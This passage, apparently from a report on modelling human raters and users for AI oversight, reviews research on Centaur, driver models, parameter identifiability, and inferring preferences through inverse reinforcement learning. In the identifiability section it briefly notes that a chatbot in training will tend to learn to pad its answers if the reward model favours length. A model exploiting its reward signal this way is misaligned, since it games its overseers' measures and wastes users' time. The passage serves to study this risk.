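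Each model's score is its average penalty −ln(p), as in reward-model training, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. For new participants in experiments from the training data, Centaur scored 0.44 and a set of specialized cognitive models scored 0.56. Centaur had the lower penalty in all but one of the experiments compared.

Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on tasks increasingly different from its training data, Psych-101. Psych-101 includes a learning task in which people choose spaceships that fly to planets with treasure. On a version about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the cognitive model 0.61, meaning that they typically gave the person's actual choice probabilities of 60% and 54%, respectively.

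The next test changed the task. Psych-101 contains games in which people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, but none with exactly three. On a three-option game called Maggie's farm, Centaur scored 0.42 and the cognitive model 0.98, which correspond to 66% and 38%. Guessing among three options would give 33%, so the cognitive model did only slightly better than chance.

The researchers also tested Centaur in an entirely new domain, using logic questions from a law school admission test. Centaur scored 1.65, better than the original Llama's 1.92. There was no cognitive model to compare because none of the training experiments resembled the task. Questions on that test normally have five possible answers. If these did too, a model that gave each answer a 20% probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur, so the result shows that fine-tuning helped but not that Centaur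 predicted accurately. Centaur also did well in six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

These results contradict the claim that structured models extrapolate better, but the comparison favored Centaur. For the magic carpets and Maggie's farm, Binz and colleagues took each cognitive model's parameters from the single most similar experiment in the training set, whereas Centaur was trained on all 160 experiments, as well as on Llama's original training text. Psych-101 also includes games with fewer and more than three slot machines, so a game with three options fell within the range of Centaur's training data. Centaur may have succeeded mainly because it had to extrapolate less.

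Later work supports the view that breadth matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes fourteen language models of different sizes trained on Psych-101. Models with 0.6 to 1 billion weights matched one with 70 billion on new participants in familiar experiments, but the larger models were clearly better on new kinds of task. A developer who tested only on new participants would miss this difference and see no reason to choose the larger model.

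### Taking away the instructions

A good score on a new task doesn't show what the model used to get it. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed Centaur's input in three ways on the four tasks where it had done best. In one version, they deleted the instructions but kept the running description of what each participant saw and did. In another, they replaced the instructions with a command to answer J every time. In the third, they deleted everything except the participant's past key presses.

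Centaur still beat the specialized cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two when it was given only past key presses. It did worse in every altered condition than with the true instructions, so the instructions and descriptions affected its predictions. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the tasks.

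The key-press result is good evidence that a model can score well on some of these experiments without any information about the task. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can use that pattern to predict them. The other two results are harder to interpret because the input still included people's past choices, the items they saw and the points they won. In one task, for example, the input shows that a participant refused to plant a certain tree and would have earned 50 points by accepting. A reader could work out the aim of the game from a few such lines.

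The false-instruction test is also hard to interpret because of how it was scored. Centaur did well by matching the choices of the original participants, who were never told to press J. Its input showed them pressing other keys, so a careful human forecaster would also have disregarded the command. The result matters more for simulation, where developers control a simulated person mainly through instructions and have no real choices to correct it with.

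Other researchers disagree about how far the shortcut extends. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also reports that Centaur beat cognitive models when its input omitted the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when its input omitted the choice history. By contrast, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports that hiding the items and feedback across 27 experiments removed 75.7% of what its models had learned and pushed them below chance. Those models clearly depended on the content of the task, but they were different models from Centaur, trained on the same data.

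### When predictions feed on themselves

Nearly all of these scores measure one-step prediction, not simulation. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain how misleading this can be. For example, a person might choose between two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds the odds swap, and a few rounds later the person switches machines. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be wrong about only one round in a hundred. But if the model has to play the game on its own, it will never switch machines.

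Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this game with its own choices as input. It adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. The original Llama was worse at one-step prediction but switched more realistically. The comparison data for this game came from a standard learning model, not people, so the results show that the two kinds of test can rank models differently but are weaker evidence of how far Centaur is from human behavior.

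Their second task did use human data. People explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as a specialized model, but it didn't show this effect when it played alone. Binz and colleagues had reported a more favorable result on the same task, in which Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, people earned 52.8, and both explored a similar amount overall. A simulator can evidently match people's average reward without reproducing the pattern the experiment was designed to detect. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, the specialized model was better at both prediction and simulation.

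Structured models can also fail in closed loop, sometimes more dramatically. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) examines a model that self-driving cars could use to anticipate human drivers. In the model, a driver chooses actions to maximize a reward, a weighted sum of four terms: keeping to a preferred speed, staying near the center of a lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other cars. The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the rewards that best explain recorded behavior.

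In drone recordings of German highways, the researchers found 5,581 cases in which a driver moved one lane to the left. The fitting procedure failed in 2,302 of them. For each of the other 3,279, they placed a simulated driver with the fitted weights in the same starting position, gave it perfect knowledge of where the surrounding cars would go, and let it drive.

All the real drivers had changed lanes safely, but the simulated drivers did so in only 40.2% of cases. They stayed behind the car in front in 18.1% of cases, hit another car in 26.7%, and left the road in 15.0%. Even their successful lane changes had smaller safety margins, with an average gap to the car ahead of 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 seconds for the real drivers.

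The model failed even without new inputs or new drivers because its assumed penalty for being near other cars covers a zone of fixed size and depends only on distance. When a real driver pulls into a gap in the left lane, she enters the zone around a car there. The fitting procedure can adjust the weights but not the zone, so it can fit her move only by giving the penalty a low weight. The simulated driver then has little reason to avoid cars. It stays in its lane, where the penalty is lower, and runs into the slower vehicle ahead. Fitting the wrong structure to real data made the failure worse, since hand-chosen weights would probably have produced only badly timed lane changes, as Siebinga and colleagues point out.

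The simulated driver also planned just a fifth of a second ahead, and the researchers didn't test a longer horizon. The result therefore applies to this reward function, not to structured driver models in general. Siebinga and colleagues recommend replacing distance with measures supported by studies of human driving, such as the time left before a collision.

A grey-box model might combine realistic structure with the flexibility to correct it. *Gray-Box Driver Modeling and Prediction*, by Inga, Flad and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes one based on the biological theory that people compose complex motions from a small set of basic movements. Ten simple equations each generate one steering movement, and a neural network selects among them based on the curve of the road and the car's position in its lane. The engineers say the model extrapolates better than a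 pure neural network.

The test by Inga and colleagues doesn't establish that their grey-box model can predict driving in new conditions. One 23-year-old student drove the same left-hand bend four times in a simulator, always at 50 km/h. The engineers trained the grey-box model and the network on two of the runs and tested them on the other two, for all six possible splits. The average test error was 2.64 degrees of steering angle for the grey-box model and 7.94 for the network. Without one split in which both models did badly, the errors were 1.5 and 4.3 degrees. The grey-box model also had an advantage because the engineers had derived its ten movements from all four runs, including the test runs. Inga and colleagues use "extrapolation" to mean prediction for any data left out of training. To support the stronger claim, they would have to test the model on a sharper bend, at a higher speed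 or with another driver.

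## Whether fitted parameters mean what they are called

In the lottery example, one observation determined the curve of expected utility theory, and the theory then gave a sensible prediction for a new lottery. Developers can't count on this with richer models, because several sets of parameter values may fit the same data equally well but give different predictions for new situations. A fitted "forgetting rate" or "taste for length" may then have little to do with how fast a person forgets or how much they like length.

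### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine its value. Wanika, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis in bioengineering*, illustrate this with very small models. Measuring 2a determines a, but measuring 2a² leaves two candidates for a, one positive and one negative. Measuring a + b leaves infinitely many possible pairs, so neither parameter is identifiable, although their sum is.

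Practical identifiability concerns real data, which are noisy and limited. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) treats it as a property of a model and a dataset together, so a better experiment can make the same parameter identifiable. It has no agreed mathematical definition, according to *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025), but many modelers test for it with profile likelihood. They fix one parameter at a series of values, refit all the others each time, and record how much worse the model fits. If the fit soon gets worse as the value moves in either direction, the data confine the parameter to a finite range. If the fit stays good however far the value moves in one direction, the data do not identify the parameter.

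Both kinds of identifiability depend on excitation, which is variation in the inputs rich enough to separate the effects of different parameters. An engineer who runs the water heater at only one voltage cannot learn how temperature depends on voltage, no matter how many readings she takes.

### The rater who likes long answers

The structured model of the rater predicts her choices with σ(a·Δq + b·Δℓ), where the quality gap Δq is in points and the length gap Δℓ is in hundreds of words. Suppose that better answers in her record are always longer, by exactly 100 words for each point of quality. Then Δq = Δℓ in every pair, and the formula reduces to σ((a + b)·Δq). Her choices can reveal only the sum. If the sum is 1.5, she might care only about quality, only about length, or about both:

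| a (quality) | b (length) | One point better, 100 words longer | 400 words of padding, no better | Choices of the longer answer in 100 test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 82% | 88% | 73 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 82% | 99.8% | 95 |

The three versions give the same results for every pair in the record, so collecting more pairs of the same kind would not help tell them apart. Their results differ widely for a chatbot that has learned to pad its answers.

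The developer can solve this with a small experiment, giving her 100 pairs in which the two answers are equally good but one is 200 words longer. The last column of the table shows how many times, on average, each version of the rater would choose the longer answer. Chance would typically move these counts by two to five, so the experiment separates the three cases. The result gives b, and subtracting b from 1.5 gives a.

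In a real record, length and quality would not coincide perfectly. Suppose one answer in each pair is better by one point and longer by either 90 or 110 words. The parameters are now structurally identifiable, because perfect data would reveal the slight difference in her choices. But if b is 0.5, she picks the better answer 81.0% of the time when it is 90 words longer and 82.5% of the time when it is 110 words longer. The developer would need roughly 53,000 of these pairs to estimate b as precisely as with the 100 test pairs.

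The test pairs take work to write, and the rater may notice the padding and judge these answers differently from ordinary ones. Even a precise value of b doesn't show whether her preference for length is a taste or a mistake.

### A model of learning and forgetting

Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, found a similar failure in a much larger structured model, which predicts whether students will answer exercises correctly. It gives each student a level of mastery between 0 and 1 on every topic, and mastery changes over time as follows:

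rate of change of mastery = learning from practice × (1 − mastery) − forgetting rate × mastery

Practice has diminishing returns, and practice on one topic can raise mastery of another. Each topic has its own forgetting rate. A logistic function turns mastery into the probability of a correct answer, with an adjustment for the topic's difficulty.

Kostanian and Beklaryan proved that, for two topics, a suitable practice schedule determines every parameter. The schedule must include a rest from all practice, so that learning stops and the fall in mastery gives the forgetting rate. If mastery drops from 0.8 to 0.6 in ten days, the rate is ln(0.8/0.6)/10, or about 0.029 per day. The schedule must also include periods in which students practice each topic alone, which show how much it helps the other, at more than one intensity. The intensity must vary because the model has one parameter for the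 maximum benefit of practice and another for how soon the benefit levels off. At a single intensity, a change in one parameter can offset a change in the other.

On artificial data from such a schedule, their formulas recovered the parameters almost perfectly, with relative errors of about 10⁻¹⁵. But the proof assumes that mastery is observed continuously and without noise. When the researchers added noise of 0.01 to the mastery levels, the parameter estimates were off by 18%. With noise of 0.02, they were off by 75%.

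Kostanian and Beklaryan then fitted the model to ordinary records of 25,000 students working on 39 topics on the learning site Junyi. The fitted forgetting rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with topic difficulty (1 would mean identical orderings). This seems to support the model, since students might well forget hard topics faster. Kostanian and Beklaryan say that researchers in their field commonly accept such correlations as evidence that a parameter is meaningful. The two tested this interpretation in several ways.

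They first shuffled the order of each student's answers, which destroys any information about forgetting but preserves the success rate on each topic. In the run they compared, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.845 to 0.829. They also fitted Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a standard model from the 1990s that has no parameter for forgetting. Its slip rate, the probability that a student who knows a skill answers wrongly anyway, had a correlation of 0.795 with difficulty.

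The fitted forgetting rates had a correlation of only 0.49 with forgetting measured directly from the records for each topic, even though the model was given the real times between exercises. Without those times, the correlation was 0.504. A version of the model with a single forgetting rate for all topics predicted answers just as well as the original.

In the most revealing test, the researchers kept the students' real practice schedules but replaced their answers with ones simulated using the same forgetting rate for every topic. The fitted rates still had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty.

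The reason lies in the equation. If a student practices steadily, mastery settles where learning and forgetting balance:

steady mastery = learning ÷ (learning + forgetting rate)

With a learning rate of 0.1, steady-state mastery is 0.67 if the forgetting rate is 0.05 and 0.5 if it is 0.1. So the fitting program can account for a low success rate by raising the forgetting rate, even if the data contain nothing about forgetting. In this steady state, changing the model's separate difficulty parameter could have the same effect, and the two explanations can't be told apart from the data. Kostanian and Beklaryan had also measured difficulty as the share of wrong answers in the same records, which made a strong correlation between difficulty and the fitted forgetting rate almost inevitable.

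The students did forget. Their accuracy was 75% when they returned to a topic within an hour and 59% when they returned after more than thirty days. But only 2.4% of answers followed a gap of a day or more, so predicting those answers accurately did little to improve the overall fit.

In a final check, the researchers simulated students whose schedules included rests and varied practice, but gave the fitting program only right and wrong answers. The program failed to recover the forgetting rates with the parameter values they had first planned. They then chose values that made forgetting easier to detect. With these values, the correlation between true and fitted rates, holding difficulty constant, was 0.40 with the answers in order and 0.03 after shuffling. A better-designed schedule helps, but each right-or-wrong answer carries little information, as does a rater's choice between two texts.

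The study gives strong evidence that the fitted rates do not measure forgetting on these records, although the replay leaves part of the original correlation unexplained. Its shuffling test takes little effort, so developers could use it too. For example, a simulated customer might have a patience parameter meant to capture how repeated questions wear people down. If a developer shuffles the turns in the transcripts and the fitted value stays the same, the parameter is probably measuring something else, such as how often customers quit overall.

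### A unique answer with the wrong meaning

Bayesian Knowledge Tracing has caused a dispute about what identifiability means. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, gave three sets of parameter values that predict the same improvement in average performance with practice. In one set, 56% of students know the skill at the start. In the other two, 36% and 1% do, but students guess correctly more often. A school using the model to decide who needs teaching would get very different advice from each set. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* explains that this ambiguity arises because the model has four parameters, but the curve of average performance depends on only three quantities.

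In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) showed that the model is in fact identifiable under mild conditions. Individual students' answers contain information that the average curve leaves out. For example, students who know a skill tend to produce long runs of correct answers, while those who guess get scattered ones.

Doroudi and Brunskill argue that people had confused identifiability with another problem, which they call semantic model degeneracy, where the best-fitting values contradict the model's own concepts. For instance, a slip rate above one half would mean that students who know a skill usually get it wrong. Doroudi and Brunskill obtained degenerate values by fitting the model to artificial data from students who learned differently from how the model assumes.

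More data would not solve this problem, because it comes from misspecification. Even if the data determine a single best value, it will be the one that best compensates for the model's mistaken form. The simulated highway drivers' low weights on keeping away from other cars arose this way.

### Feedback and feedforward in human operators

Engineers who study how people steer vehicles have long designed their experiments around identifiability. Suppose a pilot uses a stick to keep an aircraft's nose at a target angle that keeps changing. She can use feedback, correcting the error she sees between the target and the actual angle. She can also use feedforward, moving the stick in response to the target itself before an error builds up. If nothing else disturbs the aircraft, the error results from the target's movement, so the engineer cannot easily tell whether the pilot is responding to the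 error or to the target.

The usual solution is to add a second signal that pushes the aircraft off course without changing the target. Any response to this disturbance must be feedback. Once the engineer knows how the pilot corrects errors, the rest of the pilot's response to the target is feedforward. The 100 test pairs for the rater work the same way, since they change length but not quality.

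In *Constraints in Identification of Multi-Loop Feedforward Human Control Models*, Drop, Pool and colleagues (2016) used a disturbance made of ten sine waves. The slowest takes about 27 seconds per cycle, and the fastest completes nearly three cycles a second. The mixture is hard to anticipate and shows how a person responds to both slow and fast errors.

Drop and colleagues chose black-box models. Most methods require engineers to assume a structure in advance, so any conclusion about whether someone uses feedforward depends partly on that assumption. A black-box model instead predicts the next stick movement from weighted sums of recent stick movements, targets and errors. It includes a time delay for each input but no separate term for the muscles. If the best model gives weight to the target as well as the error, the engineer infers that the person uses feedforward.

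Extra parameters always help a model fit the data it learned from, so the researchers chose among candidate models using a formula that penalizes each added parameter. In tests on simulated operators, the procedure wrongly detected feedforward in an operator that used only feedback when they applied either of two standard penalties. The false response resembled real feedforward, though it was weaker and had the opposite sign. With a much heavier penalty, the procedure missed feedforward that a simulated operator did use, and the resulting models fitted about as well as those that included it.

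Bentinck, Pool and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Human Preview Control Behavior Using Subsystem Identification*, tested a structured model with a method that requires only one designed signal. They simulated an operator who could see where the target was about to go. The method's estimate of how strongly the operator responded to the upcoming target was accurate to within 1%. But for one of the two simulated vehicles, its estimate of the damping in the operator's arm, which determines how fast vibrations die out, was off by more than 200%. The fitted model still reproduced the operator's overall tracking closely, because damping mainly affects fast movements, which contribute very little to the total response. A developer who checked only the overall fit would not notice that the damping estimate was unreliable.

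### When the best-fitting network is the wrong one

Black-box models have no named parameters to misread, but researchers often make a similar inference about a whole network. If it predicts people's responses better than other models do, they conclude that it represents the world more like people do. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tests whether this inference is sound.

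One study tested 20 neural networks trained on images as models of human judgment, using millions of trials in which people saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. For each network, the researchers fitted a linear transformation, which reweights and mixes the network's internal features, to predict the human choices as well as possible. Several networks came close to the highest accuracy that the disagreement among people allows, and none was significantly better than all the others.

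Avitan and Golan then ran a model-recovery study, in which they knew which model had produced the data. They generated artificial choices from one of the fitted networks, with as much random variation as human choices have. They then refitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch and checked whether the network that had produced them predicted new ones best. They repeated this 600 times for each amount of data, using each network in turn as the source.

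With a few thousand choices, the true source won less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a random guess. It won less than half the time with 100,000 choices and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. With ten more candidates, its win rate leveled off near 70%. The errors were also systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP, repeatedly won on data from other networks.

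The flexible fitting was largely responsible for the misidentifications, because it let each network imitate the others. When Avitan and Golan restricted the transformation, they could identify the network that produced the choices more reliably, but the networks predicted human choices less well. They suggest that future experiments use images on which the candidate networks disagree. Their percentages apply to this task and these networks. The problem is harder with real people, because the process that produced their choices is not among the candidates.

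### Prediction without identifiable parameters

A developer who only wants accurate predictions might argue that it doesn't matter whether fitted parameters mean what they are called. *Integrating Crop Growth Models with Whole Genome Prediction through Approximate Bayesian Computation* makes this argument about plants. Different combinations of traits can lead to the same yield, so a modeler can't infer the traits from yields alone, but can still predict yields by averaging over all the combinations that fit.

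Grabowski, Nałęcz-Jawecki and Lipniacki (2023), in *Predictive power of non-identifiable models*, provide the best evidence for this view. They simulated a chain of four proteins in a cell, each of which activates the next, and fitted a model with nine parameters to noisy measurements of the last protein. Each parameter remained uncertain by a factor of about a hundred, but the model still predicted how the last protein would respond to two very different patterns of stimulation. It also predicted the effect of making any one parameter ten times larger or smaller. These predictions depended only on the one combination of parameters that the measurements had determined.

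However, the model could not predict the three proteins that the researchers had left out of the fit. When they stimulated the chain for one hour instead of four during training, the model's predictions became imprecise even for the protein they had measured.

The rater's unidentified parameters are harmless when quality and length differ in the same proportion as in the record, provided that the equation still holds. Suppose a new answer is five points better than its rival and 500 words longer, a bigger gap than any in the record. All three versions of the rater predict that she will choose it 99.9% of the time, because the prediction depends only on a + b. If the new answer is only 400 words longer, the proportion changes and the predictions range from 50% to 99.8%. *A Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Perspective on the Importance of Parameter Identifiability* describes the same danger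 in drug research, where a model with unidentified parameters may do well near the conditions of its original experiments but mislead when, for instance, a drug blocks a reaction.

Optimization pressure makes inputs of this kind likely in oversight. Padding an answer is usually easier than improving it, so a chatbot in training will tend to learn to pad if the reward model gives padded answers higher scores. Whether the reward model does so depends on which of the three equally good fits the developer's software happened to return.

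A partial safeguard is to keep every set of parameter values that fits, as Grabowski and colleagues did, and compare their predictions. If the predictions range from 50% to 99.8%, the developer has reason not to rely on any single figure and can see which comparisons to collect next. Flexible components make the range harder to explore, and in a hybrid model the learned part may account for an effect that a named parameter was supposed to represent.

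The safeguard also fails if the model's structure is wrong. Grabowski and colleagues fitted a model of a two-protein chain to data from the four-protein chain, and all the parameter values that fitted gave nearly the same incorrect predictions. Similarly, if a developer left length out of the rater's equation, the rater's choices would yield a precise estimate, a = 1.5, and a confident prediction that padding has no effect on her, even if length was all she cared about.

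## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

Even when a developer knows exactly how length affects a rater's choices, with b at 0.5 per hundred words, the developer can't tell from those choices whether the rater likes long answers or is making a mistake. If she enjoys detail, a chatbot should supply it, but if she mistakes length for correctness, the extra words waste her time and may hide errors from her.

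A person's behavior depends on both what she wants and how she acts on it, but an overseer usually needs to know only what she wants. The developer therefore has to separate the two while observing only her behavior.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behavior alone doesn't determine this division. They describe a person with three mathematical objects. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she wants it. A policy π lists what she does in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all her reasoning, including her biases and errors:

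p(R) = π

A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behavior if together they produce exactly her policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so the observer could learn nothing more by watching her for longer.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives meets this condition. The rater's choices are therefore compatible with liking long answers, disliking them, or not caring about length.

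This matters for an AI system that tries to serve her. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best possible result, judged by her true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function that her behavior cannot rule out gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret.

For a small example, suppose the rater faces only two pairs of answers. In one pair, the answers have the same length and she picks the right one over the wrong one. In the other, both answers are right and she picks the padded one over the concise one. Here are four compatible explanations, with the reward each assigns to her options:

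| Explanation | Right | Wrong | Padded | Concise | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Seeks the right answer, but takes length as a sign of it |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Makes these two choices whatever the rewards |

The greedy explanation gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. Because each of her choices takes a single step, this means she likes padding, which is plausible. In longer tasks the explanation becomes absurd, because it implies that someone walking to a bakery wants every step for its own sake and has no interest in bread. The anti-greedy explanation implies that she always does what she likes least, and the indifferent one that she acts mechanically and wants nothing.

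All four explanations predict the same choices, so a developer who only needs a forward model could use any of them. But a chatbot that tried to maximize these rewards would behave differently under each. It would give right answers of any length under the mistake explanation, right and padded ones under the greedy explanation, and wrong or concise ones under the anti-greedy explanation, and it could write anything under the indifferent explanation.

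### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, modelers usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Adding one short instruction, "run the planner on the reward", to a program for a compatible planner and reward gives a program for the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate explanations come close to this minimum. The greedy one, for example, adds two short rules to the program for the policy: "give 1 if the action matches the policy, otherwise 0" and "choose the action with the highest reward".

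The true explanation is probably longer because it must include which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, and the policy lacks this information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include how far each price departed from what the buyer really wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people disagree about which choices are rational and with the long failure to find a simple rule.

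A further result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the sign of every reward in the true explanation is reversed, and the planner reverses the signs back before acting, the behavior is the same and the program is only slightly longer. A preference for simple explanations therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character long. The proofs apply to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum take little code, as they do in ordinary languages.

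### Normative assumptions

People still judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot supply these assumptions. They call these normative assumptions. One example is that people rarely want to be wrong.

Even the experiment with a trusted checker relies on such an assumption. If the rater stops picking padded answers once the checker tells her that both answers are equally correct, most people would say that her earlier choices were mistakes. That judgment assumes that her choices show what she wants more reliably when she is better informed. The assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from the data, since an anti-greedy planner would fit her choices before and after the check equally well.

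Seeing how a person reaches a decision can help, but this also requires an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one hand that Bob could hold would beat hers, but he is betting as confidently as if he had it. Alice stays in. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that she probably will. In this hand, the two motives correspond to exactly opposite rewards. Her algorithm would differ depending on her motive. If she wants the money, it calculates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if that chance is above half, while if she wants to flatter Bob, it calculates the chance from his behavior and stays in if it is below half. But an observer could use the algorithm to identify her motive only if the quantity labeled "chance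 of winning" really represented her chance of winning.

More behavioral data alone therefore cannot enable a black-box model to separate what a rater wants from the mistakes she makes. A neural network that has learned her choices perfectly has learned her policy π, which is compatible with every reward function R. Developers who use the network's score as a measure of what she wants have added the normative assumption, usually without stating it, that she wants whatever she picks, apart from random noise.

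In a structured model, the assumption about how a person's wants lead to her choices is written down, so others can dispute it. The separation of wants from mistakes still depends on that assumption, and a good fit to her choices is no evidence that it is true. Some researchers have tried to learn the link between wants and choices, called the planner, from data instead. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that in 2019 Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in separate steps, but met significant practical difficulties.

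### When the behavioral model is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examined mathematically whether a roughly correct assumption about a person's planner is good enough. The algorithm they study assumes a particular planner, which they call a behavioral model, and looks for a reward function that would make this planner produce the observed policy. If the person's real planner is different, the algorithm may find the wrong reward.

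The error ranges from 0, when the inferred and true rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5 the two rewards are nearly unrelated, and almost all pairs of reward functions are about that far apart.

One of their results concerns the discount factor, the weight a person gives to a reward one step away compared with the same reward now. If the assumed factor differs at all from the real one, the algorithm cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. The same holds if the algorithm is wrong about how the person thinks actions lead to outcomes. Both results apply to the three most common behavioral models in the field, which assume that people act optimally or optimally with some randomness.

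An example adapted from theirs shows how this happens. A person can do a preparatory task or skip it. Skipping is worth 1 to her. Preparing is worth −90 now and 100 one step later. On reflection, she would weight the later value at 95%, which makes preparing worth −90 + 0.95 × 100 = 5. But she is impatient when she acts and weights it at only 90%, so preparing seems worth 0. If her choices follow the logistic function, she skips the task 73% of the time.

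Now suppose an algorithm is given the effort of preparing and the value of skipping, and assumes that she acts on her considered weight of 95%. It then has to attribute her usual skipping to a smaller gain instead of to impatience. It estimates the gain at only 94.7, which makes preparing worth about 0 (−90 + 0.95 × 94.7). An assistant that relied on this estimate would advise her to skip, although preparing is better by 4 by her own considered standard.

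A smaller gap between the two weights doesn't remove the danger. If she acts on 90% but would use 90.1% on reflection, she makes the same choices as before when the cost is 9,000 and the gain is 10,000. Preparing is really worth 10, but an algorithm that assumes 90.1% infers that it is worth 0. Any error in the discount factor matters if the rewards are large enough.

Other errors are harmless. An algorithm that assumes the wrong value for how randomly people choose still ranks all policies correctly, because that value only scales the rewards. This is true of the tired raters, whose a and b both shrink by a third.

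Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the observed policy can lead to serious errors in the inferred preferences. If a person slightly prefers A, with a score gap of 0.01, she picks it 50.25% of the time. If she prefers B by the same gap, she picks A 49.75% of the time. The two policies are almost identical but come from opposite preferences. This case isn't very worrying because she is nearly indifferent, but their theorem also covers reward functions of a fixed overall size, which can be large in some respects while differing only in small ones.

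### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found a very bad worst case but drew a more hopeful conclusion. Their negative result applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any record of actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for that person is more than half the largest possible.

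The construction changes the person's behavior at precisely the actions in the record and hardly anywhere else. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist. They therefore looked for a condition that would exclude such cases, and proved that under it

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × model error

The reward here is a set of parameters. The model error is how much higher the penalty −ln(p) is, on average, for the assumed model than for a perfect model of the person, when both use her true reward. If c is 0.5 and the model error is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, or a typical error of 0.2. Halving the model error halves the limit on the expected squared error.

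The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. The constant c measures how sharply the person's choices respond to the reward. If they hardly respond, c is close to zero and the limit is too high to be useful. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

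The paper also derives a limit for impatience, in which the model error grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor. This limit can be very loose. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the formula allows a model error of up to 40, although a model that gave each action a 50% chance could not have an error above 0.69.

The experiments were more encouraging than the formula. In three small grid worlds, simulated people moved towards a goal of unknown value, past lava and a less valuable stopping point. Some underestimated how often they would stray off course, and others were impatient. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the model error. Results were similar for simulated people playing the game Lunar Lander, whether they misjudged the spacecraft's engines or were still learning to play.

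Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and tried to infer the landing pad's position from the imitator's behavior. For the inference, they began with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the imitator. The inferred position became more accurate as the model became more humanlike.

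This is good evidence that a small modeling error need not be catastrophic, but the test was easy. Only one number was unknown, and the researchers improved the model by blending it with the correct answer. A developer who adds a bias from a psychology textbook has no guarantee that the change will make the model more accurate.

The two sets of theorems are consistent because they concern different guarantees. In the preparatory task example, suppose the developer discovers that the person acts on a weight of about 90%, and assumes 90.1% when inferring what she wants, but still uses 95% when planning for her. The inferred gain rises from 94.7 to 99.9, the calculated value of preparing becomes 4.9, and the advice is now right. With the stakes fixed, a better model of the person gave a better estimate of her reward, as Hong and colleagues would expect. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that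 holds for every possible reward function, and high enough stakes will break that guarantee if any error remains.

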